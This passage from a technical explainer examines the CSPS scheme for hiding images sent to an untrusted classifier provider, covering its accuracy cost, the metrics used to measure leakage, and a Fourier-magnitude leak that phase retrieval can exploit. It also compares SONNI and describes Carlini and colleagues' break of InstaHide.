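On Mini-ImageNet, CSPS took 28.37 seconds, while the encrypted network failed to classify a single image in 24 hours. Alam and colleagues summarise the advantage as a factor of 290. This is much lower than any ratio in their table, and they do not explain why. The test also understates how much slower encryption is, since an encrypted network as large as theirs would have taken even longer.

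The second comparison is with a 2020 system by Mishra and colleagues, which combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation. Alam and colleagues considered it the fastest alternative. They write that it "is reported to be" 5,019 times slower than CSPS, which suggests they did not run both systems on the same computer. Mishra's system also sends 60 megabytes for each CIFAR-10 prediction, about 18,000 times the size of the image.

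That last figure overstates CSPS's saving. A CIFAR-10 picture takes up about 3 kilobytes because each colour value fits in one byte, but CSPS sends an array of decimals and receives another. At the usual four bytes per number, the two arrays total about 25 kilobytes, so the real saving would be closer to 2,400 times, which is still large.

More importantly, Alam and colleagues point out that all the provable methods they knew of took longer than running the network on the user's own computer. A user who already has the model therefore saves no time by sending out encrypted pictures. Encryption makes sense when the user can't have the model, for example because its owner wants to keep it secret. CSPS does save the user work, but it offers a weaker guarantee, so the speed ratios do not compare equivalent methods.

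In 2019, Gomez and colleagues measured 89.1 milliseconds for an unencrypted classification on a small device. Encrypted classifications took between 2.1 seconds and 1 hour 33 minutes, or 24 to 63,000 times as long. The range in *FHE Can't Save Us* suggests that fully homomorphic encryption is still at least a thousand times slower than ordinary computation.

Provable methods now work at a much larger scale, however, than CSPS, which could not handle the full ImageNet. A 2026 newsletter from zkSecurity, a security company, describes MOSAIC, a system for outsourcing language models with around 70 billion weights. MOSAIC masks the matrix multiplications that make up most of such a model's computation. Its security is based on learning with errors and a related problem, and it is nearly as accurate as ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The newsletter gives no running time. A large speed gap probably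 remains for fully homomorphic encryption, but the factor of 5,000 describes one system from 2020, not a design like MOSAIC.

### A secret answer can still be false

Homomorphic encryption makes it easy to tamper with an answer. In the earlier example, the provider computed 501,276, which decrypts to 26. If it adds 10 to that number, the user gets 36. If the 26 was the score for "dog", the provider has made "dog" more likely to win without knowing any of the scores. It could also ignore the picture and return encrypted scores it chose itself. This tampering doesn't violate semantic security, because the provider learns nothing from it.

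A dishonest server can harm the model's owner in the same way. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) examines an arrangement with three parties: a client with private data, a company with a private model, and a hired server that does the computing. The client and the company each encrypt what they have under their own key. The server's answer is encrypted under both keys, so the company has to remove its encryption before the client can remove the other layer and read the result.

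Sperling and Kulkarni point out that a server working with a client can send back the encrypted model parameters in place of the answer. The company cannot tell this encrypted block from any other, so it removes its own layer of encryption. The client then decrypts the block and has part of the company's model. They can repeat this until they have all of it. The company cannot prevent the theft by reading the results first, because the results are the client's private data.

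Their defence relies on one encrypted block holding many numbers, for instance 1,024. The company reserves some of these places for test inputs whose correct answers it knows, shuffles them among the client's data, and has the server apply a similar function to them. The client sends back a hash of the test answers, a short fingerprint that does not reveal them, and the company lets the client read the real results only if the hash matches. The server does not know which places are tests, so it risks detection if it overwrites any place with a stolen parameter.

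With d places for data and m for tests, the chance of stealing k parameters undetected is at most

(d / (d + m))ᵏ

With two test places in each block of 1,024, a server stealing a 32,768-parameter model one parameter at a time has about a 1.5 in 10²⁸ chance of taking all of it without being caught. It has about a 53% chance of taking 1% of the model undetected, and on average could steal roughly 500 parameters before failing a test. With 512 test places, its chance of stealing even ten parameters undetected would be less than one in a thousand, but testing would take up half of every block.

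A failed test does not show whether the server or the client cheated. A dishonest client could therefore send a false fingerprint to get an honest server blamed, a problem that Sperling and Kulkarni leave open.

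## How are accuracy and secrecy measured, and what does the secret cost?

Heuristic schemes lack the security proof that homomorphic encryption has and rely on test scores instead, so it matters what those scores measure. Designers of locked models usually report accuracy with and without the key. CSPS has no fixed key to guess, and its designers also test whether an attacker can sort the provider's data into the right groups.

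### Accuracy with the key and without it

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class gets the highest score. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest scores. Top-5 accuracy is informative when a task has 100 classes, many of them similar, but less so with ten classes, where random guessing would score 50%.

Either figure means little without the chance level. For 100 equally common classes, random guessing gives 1% top-1 accuracy and 5% top-5 accuracy. If some classes are more common than others, a better baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. When 80% of a clinic's skin photographs show harmless moles, an attacker who always answers "harmless mole" is right 80% of the time without learning anything from the scheme.

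Testers run a locked model with the right key, a wrong key, and no key. The right-key test measures how much accuracy the lock loses compared with an unprotected network. For the wrong-key test, the tester supplies a random key of the correct form. For the no-key test, the tester submits an ordinary input without applying any key. Wrong-key and no-key accuracy can differ, as they did for pixel shuffling. A designer should report both, because a thief would choose whichever method gives higher accuracy.

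### What a low score without the key leaves open

A wrong-key test simulates a thief who accepts the model's answers as given. A low score shows only that this naive approach fails, and the correct answer may still be present in the output.

Suppose a perfect ten-class classifier encodes its labels with a secret table that leaves "ship" unchanged and renames the other nine classes. Someone who reads the codes as ordinary labels is right only about ships, which gives 10% accuracy, or chance level, if all classes are equally common. But they can decode every answer if they have one labelled picture of each class.

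Accuracy below chance without the key is also a bad sign. If a two-class model is right 5% of the time, anyone who swaps its answers is right 95% of the time. A lock should therefore reduce accuracy to chance, not to zero. Even then, a thief may be able to recover the accuracy by retraining the model or training a second network to interpret its outputs.

### Counting pairs: the adjusted Rand index

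A better test of leakage ignores the names of the groups and considers only which items are grouped together. Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, introduced such a measure, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two groupings of the same items. In the CSPS tests, these are the true classes and the attacker's clusters. The encoded labels in the ship example would score 100%, because all pictures of a class share a code.

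The calculation uses four counts, which Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, call N, P, Q and T:

- **N** is the number of pairs that can be formed from all the items.
- **P** is the number of pairs whose members belong to the same true class.
- **Q** is the number of pairs whose members are in the same cluster.
- **T** is the number of pairs that are together in both sortings.

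The index is

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

PQ/N is the expected value of T when items are assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. The index is therefore 0 on average for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. It can fall slightly below 0 if the clusters match the classes worse than random ones would.

For example, an attacker sorts four cats and four dogs into two clusters:

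| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 3 | 1 |
| Dogs | 1 | 3 |

Eight pictures form 28 pairs, so N = 28. The four cats form 6 pairs and the four dogs another 6, so P = 12. Each cluster also holds four pictures, so Q = 12. The three cats in cluster A form 3 pairs, and so do the three dogs in cluster B, so T = 6. Chance alone would give 12 × 12 / 28 = 5.14. The index is

(6 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = 0.125

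or 12.5%, even though the attacker put 75% of the pictures in the right group. The small sample accounts for part of the gap. With thousands of pictures in the same proportions, the index would be about 25%.

### Why a small index can hide a real leak

Chacón (2019), in *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand index*, writes that an ARI of 0.78 is hard to interpret. It is also unclear whether 0.82 for one pair of sortings shows closer agreement than 0.73 for another, because the chance correction can differ. He compares the index with a simpler measure, the smallest share of items that would have to move for the two sortings to match. In one of his examples, an algorithm misplaces 3 of 150 iris flowers, which gives 2% on the simpler measure and an ARI of 0.94.

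A rough conversion between the index and accuracy is possible for a large test set with K classes of equal size. If the clusters are also equal in size, and an attacker who has named them is right with frequency a and makes every kind of mistake equally often, the pair counts give

ARI ≈ ((Ka − 1) / (K − 1))²

For ten classes, this works out as follows:

| Attacker's accuracy | ARI |
|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0% |
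| 20% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 19.8% |
| 70% | 44.4% |
| 90% | 79.0% |

Because of the square, small leaks produce very low scores. An attacker who is right twice as often as chance scores barely 1% on the index. If some mistakes are more common than others, the index is higher for the same accuracy. When the groups are equal in size, the formula therefore gives the highest accuracy possible for a given index value.

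Alam and colleagues overstate their result when they interpret an index near 0% as a sign that there is "no information to be extracted". The highest score in their tests, 1.51% for the U-Net's outputs on MNIST, would allow up to 21% accuracy. The bound images for CIFAR-100 scored up to 0.61%, which would allow almost 9% accuracy, where chance is 1% because there are 100 classes. The attacker's real accuracy was probably lower, since clustering algorithms rarely make every mistake equally often, but the index can't be used to work out how much lower.

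Rare classes also have little effect on the index. Warrens and van der Hoef show that large groups dominate it, because the number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size. In their example of 336 bacterial proteins, the largest class has 43% of the proteins but 67% of the same-class pairs. A low score can therefore hide a serious privacy leak. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 photographs, of which 495 show moles, 495 show eczema and 10 show melanoma. An attacker who puts the ten melanomas in one cluster and everything else in another has found every cancer patient with no false positives, but by the formula above the ARI is only 3.8%.

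Some scores of zero mean only that the clustering algorithm failed. HDBSCAN, one of the algorithms in the CSPS tests, can label items as outliers that belong to no cluster. It gave almost the entire test set this label, and putting every item in one group always scores zero. Alam and colleagues call these zeros degenerate. The researchers did help the attacker in one way, by giving the true number of classes to the algorithms that require it.

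Clustering is also a weak attack, because the attacker has no labelled examples. On MNIST, clustering the bound images scored no more than 0.20%, but a network trained on labelled bound images could usually identify the digit.

### What the secret costs CSPS

To measure the loss of accuracy, Alam and colleagues trained the same networks without binding, unbinding or gradient reversal. The table gives top-1 accuracy for a single query, and the user's share of the computation:

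| Dataset | Without secrets | CSPS | Loss in points | User's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.80% | 98.51% | 0.29 | 25.76% |
| SVHN | 93.76% | 88.44% | 5.32 | 34.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.57% | 78.21% | 5.36 | 33.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.59% | 48.84% | 13.75 | 33.22% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 55.73% | 40.99% | 14.74 | 25.58% |

The MNIST loss is 29 images out of 10,000, which could be due to chance. On SVHN, the error rate nearly doubles, from 6.24% to 11.56%. The two datasets with 100 classes lose the most accuracy. Their top-5 accuracy falls by similar amounts, from 86.99% to 75.82% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.55% to 66.99% on Mini-ImageNet. CSPS failed on the full ImageNet, so the loss with 1,000 classes is unknown.

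The comparison makes CSPS look better because the network without secrets is itself weak. On CIFAR-10, that network makes 3.6 times as many mistakes as the unprotected ResNet-18 in the pixel-shuffling experiments, which scored 95.45%. A user who chose CSPS over that ResNet-18 would lose about 17 points of accuracy, rather than five.

Alam and colleagues acknowledge that more modern networks do better, and say this is because images bound to random secrets are hard to learn from. CSPS reached only 86.17% accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images, which fits that explanation. But the comparison network used no secrets and still scored only 83.57% on the test images. Something else must limit its accuracy, perhaps the U-Net design or the training procedure, which rotated images by up to 60 degrees and blurred them to add variety.

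### Buying the accuracy back

Averaging the predictions from several queries about the same image, each with a new secret, recovers most of the loss. For example, three queries about a cat might give these scores:

| | Cat | Dog | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Second secret | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Third secret | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Average | 57% | 33% | 10% |

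The network can give a wrong answer under one secret and the right answer under others. Averaging its outputs over several secrets reduces these mistakes, but not the ones it makes about a picture whatever the secret. Alam and colleagues found that averaging ten queries or fewer removed almost all of the difference in accuracy from the network without secrets.

However, the user has to run the prediction network once per query, not once per image, because Alam and colleagues average the final predictions. FutureComputing4AI's description of the released code also refers to an average of k predictions.

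For a single query, CSPS reduces the user's work by a factor of 2.9 to 3.9 compared with running the whole network alone. On CIFAR-10, two queries take 68% of the work of running it alone, and three take 102%. The user's work also exceeds 100% at the third query on SVHN, and at the fourth on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, though three queries on CIFAR-100 already take 99.66%. Ten queries take 2.6 to 3.5 times as much work as running the network alone.

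This undermines the main practical argument for CSPS, which is that it saves the user work. It saves work only for one or two queries, and at reduced accuracy. A user who needs ten queries would be better off processing the picture locally, which takes less work, gives about the same accuracy and reveals nothing.

Alam and colleagues argue that k queries should require less than k times the resources of one, because the user can send them together and processors handle batches efficiently. Batching could shorten the wait, but it does not reduce the number of calculations on the user's device. A user could try averaging the unbound replies before running the prediction network once. That would avoid most of the extra work, but the network was trained on single replies, and Alam and colleagues report no test of this.

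### A more accurate binding

HLB, the 2024 binding that multiplies each pixel value by a secret one, almost removes the need for repeated queries. The table compares its single-query accuracy with that of the 2022 network without secrets, and gives the highest clustering score for each kind of data that the provider sees:

| Dataset | HLB accuracy | Difference from no secrets | Outputs: convolution | Outputs: HLB | Bound images: convolution | Bound images: HLB |
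|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73% | −0.07 | 1.51% | 18.44% | 0.20% | 2.53% |
| SVHN | 94.53% | +0.77 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.81% | +0.24 | 0.21% | 0.01% | 1.23% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.82% | −3.77 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.61% | 0.01% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 59.48% | +3.75 | 0.09% | 0.02% | 0.44% | 0.00% |

HLB beats the network without secrets on three of the five datasets. The difference on CIFAR-10 is only 24 images out of 10,000, but on Mini-ImageNet it is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of test images. It would be strange if a secret made pictures easier to classify. The comparison spans two studies, though, and the 2024 paper includes no new test without secrets. According to FutureComputing4AI's *Hadamard-derived linear Binding (HLB)* (2024), the code release for that paper, the team also reused the convolution results from earlier work.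 Differences in software or chance variation between training runs could therefore explain some of the improvement.

Alam and colleagues conclude from the scores outside MNIST that HLB improves both accuracy and security. On MNIST, HLB's outputs leak more than convolution's. With HLB's score of 18.44%, an attacker could name up to 49% of the digits correctly, compared with 21% for the highest convolution score. MAP, an older binding that also multiplies value by value, did even worse on MNIST, scoring 42.43%.

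The near-zero scores for the bound images are not reassuring either, because HLB hides little more than the signs of the pixel values. If μ is 1, for example, one secret might turn the three-pixel picture (3, 0, 2) into roughly (3, 0, −2) and another into (−3, 0, 2). A distance-based clustering algorithm treats these as very different pictures, although dropping the minus signs gives (3, 0, 2) both times. Clustering the bound images after removing the signs would be an easy test, but the paper reports clustering scores only for the data as sent.

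The same weakness may explain why HLB keeps its accuracy. Two ReLU steps can remove a sign, since ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b) = |b|. The U-Net could therefore learn to restore the picture in its first layers and then process it almost as if there had been no secret.

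## How much does the fresh-secret scheme reveal to a strong attacker?

Clustering is the weakest attack that Alam and colleagues ran, because the attacker has no labels, and it scored at most 1.51% against CSPS. They also tested attackers who train on labelled data. These attackers do little better than guessing from the U-Net's outputs, but they correctly identify four out of five handwritten digits from the bound images.

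### Training on labelled data

The attacker in these tests knows everything except the secrets. In one test, it trains a new classifier to predict the class from the U-Net's output, r. Alam and colleagues give this classifier the same name as the adversarial network, so it seems to have the same small design. In the other test, the attacker trains on the bound image, x̂. The table compares both attacks with a user who has the secret and someone who always guesses the most common class.

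| Dataset | Most common class | Attacker with outputs | Attacker with bound images | User with the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.35% | 19.72% | 81.23% | 98.51% |
| SVHN | 19.59% | 21.13% | 39.61% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 12.91% | 43.40% | 78.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 2.66% | 16.58% | 48.84% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 1% | 4.68% | 16.00% | 40.99% |

The outputs reveal even less on SVHN than Alam and colleagues claim. They describe 21.13% as 2.1 times random guessing, but 5,099 of the 26,032 test pictures show a 1, so anyone who always answers "1" scores 19.59%. (The VTB version that Alam and colleagues tested in 2024 also scored exactly 19.59% on SVHN, so that network had probably learned only to answer "1".)

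Alam and colleagues summarise the strong attacker's success as 1.5 to 4.7 times random guessing. That range applies only to the outputs, and the CIFAR-10 figure for outputs falls below it, at 1.3. With the bound images, the attacker's success is about 16 times random guessing on both datasets with 100 classes.

They call the bound-image attacker the most extreme case and note that it still does worse than the user on every dataset. They add that 81.23% is not impressive, since a simple linear model can reach 92% on ordinary MNIST digits. But the user's accuracy is a poor benchmark for privacy. A clinic would still worry if its provider could diagnose patients about half as often as the clinic's own system.

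### Why the bound images matter more than the outputs

The provider computes r from x̂ using weights it holds, so it can use any method of reading the class from r to read the class from x̂ by running the U-Net first. The best attack on the bound images must therefore be at least as good as the best attack on the outputs, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

Gradient reversal therefore cannot protect the user from the provider. At best, it protects the replies from someone who sees only those replies, such as an eavesdropper on the return connection.

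Alam and colleagues consider the bound images a poor target in realistic settings, because the same pictures can be sorted into different sets of classes. For example, a user might sort portraits by age or by expression, and the portraits alone do not show which. This is a reasonable point about hiding the task, but the ambiguity gives no protection once the provider has guessed the task, or if the provider just wants to know the age of the people in the portraits.

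### Two attempts to recover the picture

Alam and colleagues also tried to undo the binding. Their first inversion attack uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs two collections of images through a standard network and compares the resulting features. A lower distance means that the collections look more alike. The attacker has a copy of the training images and proceeds as follows:

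1. Guess a secret.
2. Unbind x̂ with the guess.
3. Measure how realistic the result looks, using the FID.
4. Adjust the guess by gradient descent to make the result look more realistic, and repeat.

In the second attack, the attacker has example secrets and their bound images, and trains a network to predict the secret from the bound image. Alam and colleagues describe this network in their conference slides as unbinding the images directly.

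They judged both attacks by eye. They printed a few example images for each dataset and concluded that the attacker cannot recover anything meaningful. They gave no similarity score and did not test whether a classifier could still recognise the class in the failed reconstructions.

Both attacks also have weak training signals. The first uses the FID, which can improve when pictures look more realistic, even if they are the wrong pictures. The FID also compares collections of images, whereas each bound image has its own secret. The second attack minimises the squared error of the predicted secret. If several secrets are equally plausible, the prediction with the smallest expected error is their average, which may not match any of them.

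### What binding hides and what it leaves visible

The published definitions determine exactly what a bound image reveals. Projection gives the secret a magnitude of 1 at every frequency, so binding leaves the image's magnitudes unchanged.

The image's phases, by contrast, stay hidden. At each frequency, binding adds the secret's phase to the image's. The user draws the secret from normally distributed random numbers, so its phase is equally likely to be any angle. The sum is then also equally likely to be any angle, whatever the image's phase, so it carries no information about that phase. At the few frequencies where a real-valued image has a real number instead of a complex one, the secret flips the sign with probability one half, which hides the sign equally well.

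CSPS therefore acts as a perfect one-time pad for the phases but does not protect the magnitudes. The earlier example, x = (1, 2, 0, 1) with the secret (0, −1, 0, 0), shows both effects. So does the secret (−½, ½, ½, ½), which also meets the projection condition and turns x into (1, 0, 2, 1).

| Frequency | Original | First secret | Second secret | Magnitude in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
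| 1 | 1 − i | 1 + i | −1 + i | √2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 + i | 1 − i | −1 − i | √2 |

The magnitude at frequency 0 reveals a picture's total brightness. A two-dimensional transform handles each colour channel separately, so a provider who receives ordinary pixel values learns the average amount of red, green and blue. A blank picture stays blank. For example, the first secret turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (−1, −1, −1, −1).

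The magnitudes are also the only information that leaks. Two pictures with the same magnitudes produce bound images with exactly the same probabilities, so no attacker can tell them apart. The classifier that recognised 81.23% of bound MNIST digits must therefore have relied on the magnitudes, even if it was not designed to compute them. An attacker who computed them first might do better, because they would not have to learn to ignore the random phases.

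### Does CSPS also project the image?

This derivation would fail if CSPS also projected the image, because every magnitude would then be 1. Alam and colleagues describe projecting both vectors in their background section, but in their training algorithm and appendix they project only the secret and bind it to the unmodified image. The *hrr* library, which accompanies the CSPS work, has separate functions for projection and binding. Its documentation mentions an example that binds an image and recovers it without loss, which would be impossible if the software had discarded the image's magnitudes.

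The attack results also support this. If both the image and the secret had magnitude 1 everywhere, the bound image would be noise unrelated to the picture, and a classifier trained on bound images could only guess.

### What repeated queries add

The provider can link repeated queries by their magnitudes. But only the random phases change between copies, so the provider learns nothing more about the picture from nine further copies than it could from the first.

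Alam and colleagues tested this by training an attacker on several versions of each image, bound with different secrets. Its accuracy improved slightly on MNIST but not on the other datasets. The derivation rules out any gain for a perfect attacker, but an imperfect one can still gain a little because averaging reduces the errors that particular random phases cause.

Linking queries can be harmful in itself. The provider can see that two customers sent the same photograph, or that one customer sent it again a month later. It can also compute the magnitudes of any picture it already has, such as a published photograph or a leaked document, and look for them among the queries. This takes no training, and with hundreds of magnitudes to compare, a false match between different photographs is very unlikely. The search works only if the user and the provider prepared the picture in the same way,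 since cropping or resizing changes the magnitudes.

The fresh secret limits the damage from such a match. A provider that recognises a picture can calculate that query's secret, but this does not help it read any other query.

### From magnitudes back to a picture

Magnitudes without phases look useless to a person. In *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks*, Uelwer, Hoffmann and Harmeling (2021) replaced a picture's phases with random ones, as CSPS does, and the picture became unrecognisable. When they kept the phases and randomised the magnitudes, the picture only gained some cloudy patches.

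Networks trained on ordinary pictures depend on phase too. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026), randomising the phases of the signals inside four image classifiers reduced accuracy to chance. But an attacker can instead use a network trained on altered images. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) reports that convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from different combinations of magnitudes and phases learned useful information from both. This fits the 43.40% that the attacker achieved on bound CIFAR-10 images.

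Recovering the picture itself from the magnitudes is a well-known problem called phase retrieval, which comes up in optics because most detectors record the strength of light but not its phase. In general, the magnitudes do not determine the picture. A 28 × 28 digit has 784 pixels but only 394 separate magnitudes, because most frequencies come in mirrored pairs with equal magnitudes, like frequencies 1 and 3 in the table. Shifting a picture with wrap-around, or turning it by 180 degrees, also leaves every magnitude unchanged. For example, the second bound list above, (1, 0, 2, 1), is the original read backwards.

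Researchers often make the problem easier by oversampling, which means surrounding the picture with blank pixels before the transform to get more magnitudes. *Untrained neural network embedded Fourier phase retrieval from few measurements* (2023) notes that most published simulations assume oversampling. CSPS adds no blank pixels, so the provider faces the harder version of the problem.

An attacker can make up for missing magnitudes by knowing what the pictures are likely to show. Uelwer and colleagues trained a chain of five networks to rebuild pictures from magnitudes without oversampling. The first network produces a small, coarse picture. Each later network takes the magnitudes and the previous picture and produces a more detailed one. An attacker can train the networks using only sample pictures and the magnitudes computed from them, without labels, secrets or bound images.

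On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the best reconstructions averaged 0.88 for MNIST digits, 0.87 for a mix of letters and digits, 0.81 for clothing and 0.66 for cursive Japanese characters. An older method that uses no training scored 0.57 on MNIST and failed on most pictures. Uelwer and colleagues corrected for shifts and half-turns before scoring, which is lenient because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Even so, a bound MNIST digit has exactly the magnitudes that these networks take as input, so the results should carry over to CSPS almost unchanged, though Alam and colleagues did not try this attack.

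The evidence is weaker for photographs. *A Closer Look at Reference Learning for Fourier Phase Retrieval* (2021) gives mean squared errors of 0.036 for MNIST, 0.014 for SVHN and 0.035 for CIFAR-10, without oversampling or any other aid. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.035 means a typical pixel is wrong by about 19% of the full range. Uelwer and colleagues reduced the MNIST error to 0.012 with trained networks, but they did not test the networks on photographs.

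A similar attack had broken an optical cipher five years before CSPS. In *Ciphertext-only attack on optical cryptosystem with spatially incoherent illumination*, Liao, He and colleagues (2017) studied a system in which light from a picture passes through ground glass. The glass is the key, and it convolves the picture with a random speckle pattern. They showed that the encrypted picture has almost the same autocorrelation as the original. Autocorrelation measures how well a picture matches shifted copies of itself, and it contains the same information as the magnitudes.

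The attack starts from a random guess, then repeatedly transforms it, replaces its magnitudes with the known ones, transforms it back, and suppresses the pixels that are probably blank. After 1,000 rounds, it produced a recognisable "5". It also recovered the letters "SZU" from a different encrypted picture. It did not use the key or any knowledge of the picture in either case.

The attack recovered distorted letters, and it failed when the letters were less than 0.2 millimetres high. Liao and colleagues also explain that the non-blank part of the picture should cover no more than a quarter of the recorded image. A digit on a blank background might nearly meet this condition, but a photograph that fills its frame does not. CSPS is easier to attack in one respect, because projection makes the autocorrelations match exactly instead of approximately.

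The user could fix this leak by replacing every picture's magnitudes with the same standard set before binding. Neither the bound image nor the U-Net's output would then reveal anything about the picture, however powerful the attacker. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* gives some reason to think that enough information would remain for the user, because replacing each image's magnitudes with an average inside several of the classifiers left accuracy close to normal. But the U-Net might not learn to process bound images that look like pure noise to the provider. Alam and colleagues did not test this variant.

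### A theorem about linear models

Alam and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about attackers who use linear models. Such an attacker has n labelled bound images and looks for a list of weights w such that the weighted sum w · x̂ predicts the class. The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels:

R = (1/n) · E[ max over w of Σ σᵢ (w · x̂ᵢ) ]

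Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by coin toss, E is the average over the tosses, and w has length at most 1. If R is high, a model can do well on its training examples by fitting noise, so its training score is a poor guide to its score on new examples. Alam and colleagues state that R is O(n), meaning it grows at most in proportion to n, and conclude that the problem is "likely not linearly learnable".

An upper bound cannot support this conclusion, because it does not establish a lower bound. The proof obtains its bound by replacing the single list w with a separate list for every image. This gives the attacker far more freedom than a real one has, so it can only increase the maximum. The last line also drops the factor 1/n. With that factor restored, the bound would not grow with n.

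A standard calculation gives a much smaller bound. Binding with a projected secret does not change an image's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. In the example, those squares add up to 6 before binding and 6 after it with either secret. For any fixed set of signs, the best w points in the direction of Σ σᵢ x̂ᵢ, and the maximum equals the length of that sum. The random signs make the cross terms cancel on average, so the length is at most √n · M on average, where M is the length of the longest image. Dividing by n gives

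R ≤ M / √n

This is the usual bound for images without secrets. With 10,000 examples it is M/100, and it keeps falling as the attacker collects more.

Linear attackers do struggle with CSPS, but for a simpler reason. The secrets s and −s are equally likely, so x̂ and −x̂ are too. A linear rule that chooses between two classes by checking whether w · x̂ is positive gives opposite answers for x̂ and −x̂, so it is right exactly half the time.

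Real attackers are not restricted to such rules. They can first compute magnitudes, a non-linear feature that stays the same when the secret flips an image's sign, and then train any classifier on them, even a linear one.

### The designers' reply, and the attacks they did not try

Alam and colleagues reply that CSPS is meant to hide the task, which an attacker with labelled training data already knows. After testing stronger attackers than they designed CSPS to resist, they expect that any successful attack will "require some scientific advancement".

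The strong attacker is more realistic than this reply suggests. It does not need the user's own training set. For common tasks, such as recognising digits or animals, a provider can download labelled pictures and, because the method is public, bind them with its own secrets. Phase retrieval does not need a scientific advance either, since its basic algorithms date from the 1970s.

Several attacks that follow from the magnitude leak are missing from their tests:

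- training a classifier directly on the magnitudes
- rebuilding pictures with a trained phase-retrieval network
- searching the queries for pictures that the provider already has
- comparing the magnitudes with those of public image collections to find out what sort of pictures the user sends

The last of these would test whether the scheme achieves its aim. The provider also knows the size of the pictures and whether they are in colour, which already narrows down the possibilities.

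When Alam and colleagues tried other binding operations in 2024, they repeated only the clustering attack. The binary version of one operation, MAP, hides only the signs of the pixel values and lacks even the slight noise that HLB adds, so a provider who drops the minus signs recovers an ordinary picture exactly. Outside MNIST, the clustering scores for images bound with MAP were at most 0.01%, but Alam and colleagues do not specify which version of MAP they used.

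## What happened when outsiders attacked similar schemes?

The random-sign mask that is the weak point of HLB and MAP had already failed in InstaHide, a scheme for hiding private training pictures. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered the pictures. Outsiders have since broken other heuristic schemes, including some for language models.

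### How InstaHide mixed pictures

Huang, Song, Li and Arora designed InstaHide in 2020 so that an untrusted party could train a classifier on encoded pictures. The owner blends two private pictures with several public ones and then flips signs at random:

encoded picture = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λₖpₖ₋₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the private pictures, the p's are public pictures, and the λ's are random weights that add up to 1. σ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and ∘ multiplies value by value. The strongest version blends six pictures, so k = 6.

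For example, suppose a pixel is 0.5 in a private cat picture, 1 in a private dog picture, and 0 and −1 in two public pictures. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the blend is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the encoded value is either 0.4 or −0.4. The owner blends the labels too, so the blended picture's label is 0.4 cat and 0.3 dog.

Training makes many passes over the data, and the owner re-encodes every picture for each pass with different partners, weights and signs. The designers argued that an attacker would have to search through combinations of public pictures, whose number grows exponentially with k.

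Carlini and colleagues avoided that search:

1. They dropped all the minus signs, which turns both 0.4 and −0.4 into 0.4.
2. They trained a network to recognise whether two encodings share a private picture. It was right 91% of the time, and a second network that compared an encoding with four others from the same picture was right 96% of the time.
3. They read the weights from the blended labels.
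4. They treated the public pictures as noise and adjusted their guesses at the private pictures until the blends matched.

InstaHide's designers had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures, so each picture appeared in about 100 encodings. The attack took less than an hour and produced near-copies of all 100 pictures. Blending more public pictures into each encoding (raising k) would not have helped, because a blend of many pictures looks more like ordinary random noise, which averages out.

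Encoding each picture only once would not have been safe either. To attack such encodings, Carlini and colleagues trained a network to restore the missing signs, much as software adds colour to black-and-white photographs. They then subtracted the public pictures that most resembled the blend, which requires access to the collection of public pictures. In a test with three public pictures per blend, the attack identified all three in 69% of cases.

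InstaHide won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. In *InstaHide disappointingly wins Bell Labs Prize*, Carlini objected that InstaHide's designers had never defined what they meant by "private", so nobody could prove them wrong. By his account, they responded to an attack on the scheme by saying they had not intended it to be bullet-proof.

### Why a useful encoding gives something away

Carlini and colleagues also proved limits on any scheme that publishes encoded examples for others to train on. In one theorem, an owner encodes one of two datasets of n examples that differ in a single example. If the encoding is useful at all, an attacker can tell which dataset the owner encoded with an advantage over guessing of about 1/(3n). For 50,000 pictures, that is less than one in 100,000. This advantage rules out cryptographic secrecy, but it is so small that it would rarely matter in practice.

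Another theorem describes a larger leak. Suppose people can use the same encoded portraits to train classifiers for many unrelated questions, such as whether someone wears glasses or is smiling. An attacker trying to tell whether an encoding came from portrait A or B can run all the classifiers on it and compare their answers with both portraits. If A and B differ on 20 questions and each classifier is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker picks the correct portrait about 97% of the time.

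This argument does not rule out an encoding made for only one question. For example, the owner could replace every picture with its correct label, which reveals nothing else. But an owner who can already label every picture doesn't need to train a classifier. Carlini and colleagues prove more generally that if an encoding for one task hides everything except the class, someone can extract a nearly perfect classifier from it.

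### NeuraCrypt's random network

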